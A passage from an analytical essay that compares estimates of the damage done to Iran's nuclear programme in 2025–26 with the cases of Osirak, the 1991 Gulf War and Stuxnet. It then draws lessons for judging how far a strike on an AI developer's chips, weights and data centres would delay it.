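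The Israeli commission that estimated a setback of "many years" added that the achievement could last indefinitely if Iran got no access to nuclear material. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* estimates breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. If Iran could use its whole stockpile and had a hidden reserve of centrifuges, breakout would take roughly one to three months. If the strikes had destroyed or buried its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent, it would take at least six to 12 months. The difference between the two cases comes from the uranium rather than from the damage to buildings, though CSIS calls any such figure highly speculative.

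The allies also disagreed about the baseline. Before the war, American analysts thought Iran would need at least three months to assemble a weapon it could deliver, while Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days. If both had then agreed that Iran would need a year after the strikes, the Americans would have reported a setback of at most nine months and the Israelis one of more than 11.

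The Americans and Mossad may also have made different assumptions about how Iran would recover. CSIS suggests that the Americans assumed Iran would repair the damaged sites, while Mossad reportedly expected it to abandon them for new ones.

But some of the estimates contradicted each other on matters of fact. The DIA believed that the centrifuges were largely intact, while Grossi thought it extremely unlikely that any had survived at the three sites, because they are so sensitive to vibration. Resolving this required someone to go underground and look, not better definitions, but Iran soon passed a law that kept inspectors out.

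### Where the uranium went

Before the war, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency could be that precise because its inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. Once the bombing began, nobody outside Iran could say with confidence where the material was.

American officials changed their account of the uranium stockpile within a week. Vice President JD Vance first suggested that Iran had moved it, and others in the administration then said it had been at the sites throughout. Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio later argued that the stockpile's condition didn't matter, because Iran had lost the plants needed to turn it into a weapon. Israeli officials believed the uranium was buried at Isfahan and Fordow. Iran had told the IAEA on the first day of the war that it was taking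 "special measures" to protect its nuclear material, which Grossi took to mean that Iran had moved the material.

In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of Iran's nuclear stockpile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog hasn’t been able to verify Iran’s stockpile* (2025). This is more serious than a missed visit, because inspectors track nuclear material through an unbroken chain of measurements and seals, and after a gap they have to establish the inventory again.

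The location of Iran's enriched uranium became a little clearer in 2026. In late February the IAEA confirmed for the first time that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent in the Isfahan tunnels, according to Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026), which cites Reuters. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance. Grossi later described an image from 9 June 2025, four days before the first Israeli strike, of a truck carrying 18 blue containers into the Isfahan complex, according to the Greek outlet Reporter.gr. The IAEA believes the containers held highly enriched uranium and are probably still there.

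The quantity of uranium at Isfahan is still in dispute. Reuters has reported that the IAEA believes about half the stock was there. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, puts 265 to 287 kilograms at the site, or 60 to 65 per cent of the total, with most of the rest at Fordow and Natanz. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* gives the Institute's figures alongside an IAEA estimate that would put nearly all of the stock at Isfahan.

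In November 2026, 17 months after the first strikes, Iran was still refusing inspectors access to the bombed sites. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the IAEA could not verify the location or state of the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or find a further 8.6 tonnes of less enriched uranium. The agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of the material.

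### What the second war revealed

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The war gave journalists and legislators a reason to ask what the first strikes had achieved, and it produced the best public evidence on how accurate the 2025 estimates were.

Some of that evidence came from US intelligence officials who spoke anonymously to Reuters. According to The Express Tribune's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026), American agencies estimated before June 2025 that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. After the June strikes they raised the estimate to about nine months to a year, and two months of war in 2026 had not changed it. If both ends of the range moved together, the 2025 strikes added about six months to the estimate.

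The DIA's early figure therefore looks better than its critics claimed, at least as an estimate of how long Iran would need to make one bomb. But the DIA may have reached it partly by mistake. Sources told The Jerusalem Post that the strikes had eliminated the vast majority of Iran's roughly 20,000 centrifuges, although a sizable number survived deep underground. If so, the report was wrong about the centrifuges, but its time estimate was still roughly right because Iran had already done so much of the enrichment.

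The later estimate is better considered than the first, but it is also unverified. It comes from the same group of agencies, still without inspectors. It also measures how long Iran would need if it decided to rush for a bomb. Davenport notes that neither attacker had presented intelligence that Iran had made that decision. If it had not, the baseline contained no date on which Iran would have had a weapon, and the six months were added to the length of a hypothetical rush.

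Iran's conduct after the strikes can't show which estimate was right. No public evidence shows that Iran has resumed enrichment, which fits both the Pentagon's estimate of one to two years and Israel's of "many years". It also fits Grossi's "matter of months", since he said that Iran could resume, and it may have chosen not to. The evidence is also incomplete because the IAEA has never visited an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan in June 2025, and doesn't know exactly where it is. The second war began after eight months, so if Iran restarts a plant in 2027, analysts will struggle to say how much of the delay each attack caused.

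There were some signs of recovery work. A research institute found little new damage to enrichment plants in 2026 but reported strikes on sites linked to building the weapon itself, according to The Jerusalem Post. Israel said scientists at one of these sites, Min Zadai, were developing key weapon components. This claim also helped to justify the strike, so it needs independent support.

*US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) describes the Institute's finding that the attacks had significantly damaged weaponisation work. The estimated time to a bomb nevertheless stayed the same. Reuters' sources said this was because the American strikes had concentrated on conventional military targets. Weaponisation may also not have been the slowest step, in which case damage to the workshops would not lengthen the total time.

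### Who wanted which answer

President Trump said within days of the 2025 strikes that they had "obliterated" the programme. The word gives no duration or milestone, so no later finding could clearly refute it. The Washington Examiner's *Iran nuclear program set back one to two years* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman also claimed the "total obliteration of Iran's nuclear ambitions" at the briefing where the Pentagon gave its estimate of one to two years. That estimate is inconsistent with obliteration in the ordinary sense, because it implies that the programme could return within two years.

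The White House cited the number and weight of the bombs as evidence of the damage, and said everyone knew what happened when such bombs were dropped accurately. The attacker already knew what it had dropped, but this did not show how much damage the bombs had done under the mountain. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that anyone who doubted the devastation was trying to undermine the president. Two months later he dismissed the DIA's director, Jeffrey Kruse, without giving a detailed public reason. Whatever his motive, analysts at the agency could conclude that reporting an unwelcome finding might harm their careers.

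Allies had reasons to back each other's accounts of the strikes. *Israel Says Iran’s Nuclear Weapons Program Set Back by ‘Many Years’* (Benson, 2025) reports that the White House published the Israeli commission's statement before Israel did. The statement supported both governments' claims of success, although the commission may well have believed it.

By early 2026 the American government needed a different assessment of the damage, because a ruined nuclear programme would be a weak reason for another war. On 4 March Trump told congressional leaders that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon if the United States had not struck within two weeks. TIME (2026) compared this claim with the written testimony of his director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, who wrote that Iran had made no effort since June to rebuild its enrichment capability. Trump's claim also conflicts with US agencies'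 estimate at the time of nine months to a year.

Gabbard did not read that passage aloud. She instead told senators that before the new war Iran was "trying to recover from the severe damage" to its nuclear infrastructure (Gabbard, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). Roll Call's *Threats hearing leaves unanswered questions on Iran war* (2026) judged that the two versions contradicted each other. Both could be true, since a state can repair other facilities without rebuilding its enrichment plants, but the spoken version fitted the case for war much better.

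Iranian officials faced a similar conflict. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, said the attacks had achieved nothing significant, and a member of parliament claimed that the infrastructure was intact. But the foreign ministry's spokesman admitted that the installations were badly damaged. His admission deserves more weight than their claims because it went against what his government was telling the public. Vance's acknowledgement that Washington didn't know whether it had destroyed the uranium does too, for the same reason.

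### Iraq in 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. The Israeli government said that Iraq intended to use it to make atomic bombs. There was little doubt about the physical damage, and many people still cite the raid as having successfully delayed Iraq's nuclear programme.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, challenged that view in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), using Iraqi sources that became available after Saddam Hussein fell. She found that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the attack, although some of its leaders were interested in one. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and international inspectors and French technicians would have been watching it.

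The attack gave Saddam a reason to commit himself to a nuclear weapons programme. He released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist, from detention and put him in charge of a secret effort to enrich uranium. The staff grew from a few hundred to several thousand over the decade. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the raid started a covert weapons programme and forced it to take a slower and harder technical route, but that Iraq was still close to being able to build a bomb by 1991.

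CSIS emphasises the slower route and notes that Iraq found it extremely difficult to continue covertly. The two accounts largely match on what happened after 1981 but differ on what would have happened without the raid. If Saddam would have sought a bomb anyway, losing the reactor probably delayed him. If he would have gone another ten years without seriously pursuing one, the raid brought forward the date of a possible bomb, so the setback was negative. Both views are consistent with Iraq having no bomb by 1991, so that fact alone can't show which is right.

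The aftermath of Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor was simpler, since Syria never rebuilt it. But North Korea had helped develop the reactor, and Syria had far less nuclear capability of its own than Iraq did.

### Iraq in 1991

Ten years after Osirak, an American-led coalition bombed Iraq to drive it out of Kuwait and made its nuclear programme one of the targets. A week into the campaign, President George H. W. Bush said the attacks had put Saddam out of the business of building nuclear bombs for a long time to come.

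The US Air Force later commissioned an independent study, the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), led by the historian Eliot Cohen. It found that the target list just before the war contained two nuclear sites. After the war, UN inspectors identified more than 20 sites in the weapons programme, 16 of which they called main facilities. The survey judged that the bombing had done little more than inconvenience Iraq's plans for a nuclear weapon.

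Bush's claim may have been reasonable for the targets his commanders knew about. But most of the important sites were missing from the target list, so the damage estimate could not account for them, and better photographs of the bombed sites would not have corrected the error.

The inspectors succeeded because Iraq had lost the war and the ceasefire terms required it to let them in. Even so, Iraqi officials hid and moved equipment. In June 1991 inspectors photographed a convoy of lorries carrying large machines for separating uranium isotopes, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. A few months later, inspectors seized documents that revealed more about the weapon design.

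After Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected in 1995, Iraq admitted that it had begun a crash effort after invading Kuwait to extract enriched uranium from its reactor fuel for a single bomb, and that the coalition's bombing had stopped this work. The air campaign's official critics did not know this in 1993, so although the first estimate was far too favourable, their correction may have gone somewhat too far.

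### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that disrupted the centrifuges at Natanz, mainly in 2009 and 2010. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, although neither government has officially accepted responsibility. It is a useful comparison because IAEA inspectors visited the plant throughout and published counts of its centrifuges.

By those counts, the number of centrifuges Iran was feeding with uranium fell from about 4,900 in mid-2009 to about 3,800 by early 2010. In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Stuxnet could have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed. According to the journalist David Sanger (2012), the Obama administration's internal estimates put the setback to the nuclear programme at 18 months to two years.

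Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, questioned such claims in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013). She argued that the evidence was circumstantial, partly because Iran's early centrifuges often broke on their own. IAEA figures also showed that the plant's capacity to enrich uranium grew over the period, even though fewer machines were running. She thought the attack might have helped Iran in the end by exposing weaknesses in its security.

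The Institute had already accepted part of this. In a February 2011 update, it wrote that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the growth of the uranium stock. It answered the objection about rising output, in effect, by saying that the plant would have expanded faster without the attack. The German security expert Ralph Langner gave another answer in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), arguing that Stuxnet's designers wanted to wear machines out gradually and make the engineers doubt their own work, so a count of broken centrifuges would miss part of the effect.

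Both replies are plausible, but they make the claim harder to check. Outsiders could count Iran's centrifuges every few months but could not know how many would have been running without Stuxnet, and the dispute over a few months of lost time has continued for years.

### From uranium and centrifuges to weights and chips

The closest AI equivalent of Iran's 60 per cent uranium is a checkpoint or a finished set of weights. Destroying the machines that produced any of these does not undo the work already done. CSIS estimated that breakout would take one to three months with the stock and six to 12 months without it. In the earlier example of an interrupted training run, the delay was 51.5 days with a recent copy and 171 days without one. In both cases, the attacker can say little about timing until it knows what survived.

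Like chips, centrifuges are numerous, delicate and useful only with reliable power. But a small surviving fraction matters much more in the nuclear case. A few hundred advanced centrifuges could eventually enrich enough uranium for one weapon, according to sources who spoke to The Jerusalem Post. That is 1 or 2 per cent of the machines Iran had. If 2 per cent of a 100,000-chip cluster survived, those 2,000 chips would need more than four years to finish a training run that had 30 days left on the full cluster.

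Centrifuges and AI chips differ even more in how quickly they can be replaced. In one scenario, CSIS assumed that Iran could still make 75 to 100 centrifuges a month. At that rate it would need 17 to 22 years to replace 20,000, although newer models do more work than the ones it lost. An AI developer whose chip stock grows 2.5-fold a year would need about eight months to recover from losing 90 per cent of it, as long as deliveries continued.

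The deaths of scientists are harder to convert into an estimate of delay. Israeli strikes killed at least 14 leading nuclear scientists in June 2025, according to an Israeli ambassador cited in CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*. CSIS argues that Iran lost their tacit knowledge, the practical experience that manuals don't contain. David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, thinks their deaths make it considerably less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. No public estimate separates the effect of these deaths from that of the damage to buildings.

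The 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor is a better guide to a strike on a data centre, because most of the researchers would be working somewhere else. Iraq's scientists survived, and the government then gave them more money and a clearer task. An AI developer's staff could also get more government support after an attack, though they would probably face tighter secrecy and restrictions on travel.

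AI has no equivalent of nuclear inspectors. In Iran they provided an inventory before the strikes, and in Iraq they found the sites that the attackers had missed. During Stuxnet they supplied the figures that both sides of the argument used. No international body keeps an inventory of any country's AI chips or checkpoints. Analysts assessing a strike in China would start from a total of somewhere between 1.6 and 2.9 million chips, whereas the IAEA could start from 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Iran.

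Nuclear work also leaves physical traces. Inspectors can wipe a surface and detect particles of enriched uranium years after the work has stopped. A developer that finishes a training run and deletes the logs leaves nothing comparable in the building.

### Where the comparison fails

The largest difference is that an AI developer can easily copy its model weights. A given stock of uranium can be in only one place, so an attacker gains something by burying it, and a satellite image may show a truck moving it. Israel's estimate of "many years" depended on keeping Iran from its nuclear material. The same condition would almost certainly fail for an AI developer, because the attacker would have to cut the developer off from every copy of the weights.

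A state under sanctions can't buy or rent centrifuges on the open market, and Iran's difficulty in replacing them was largely in its own workshops. An AI developer can order or rent replacement chips, but it then depends on its suppliers, so governments that control exports may be able to prolong the loss without another strike.

Iran's incentives also differed from an AI developer's, so its long pause in enrichment after the strikes is a poor guide to how soon a developer would try to resume. Iran could leave its enrichment plants idle for 17 months and keep most of the political value of its stockpile, because it might still build a bomb. An AI company that stopped training for that long would lose customers and staff to its competitors.

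The requirements for a leading AI model also change faster than those for a nuclear bomb. Physics fixes the amount of enriched uranium a bomb needs, so a year's delay means much the same in 2026 as it did in 1981. By the time an AI developer has restored its old stock of chips, that stock may no longer be enough for a leading model.

Evidence also arrives too slowly for a field that moves as fast as AI. The survey that corrected the claims about Iraq appeared two years after the bombing, and Braut-Hegghammer's study appeared 30 years after the strike on Osirak. In the earlier calculation, a strike that destroyed 90 per cent of a developer's chips delayed a milestone due in a year by four months. The developer would therefore reach it 16 months after the strike, eight months before a survey that took as long as the one on Iraq could correct the estimate.
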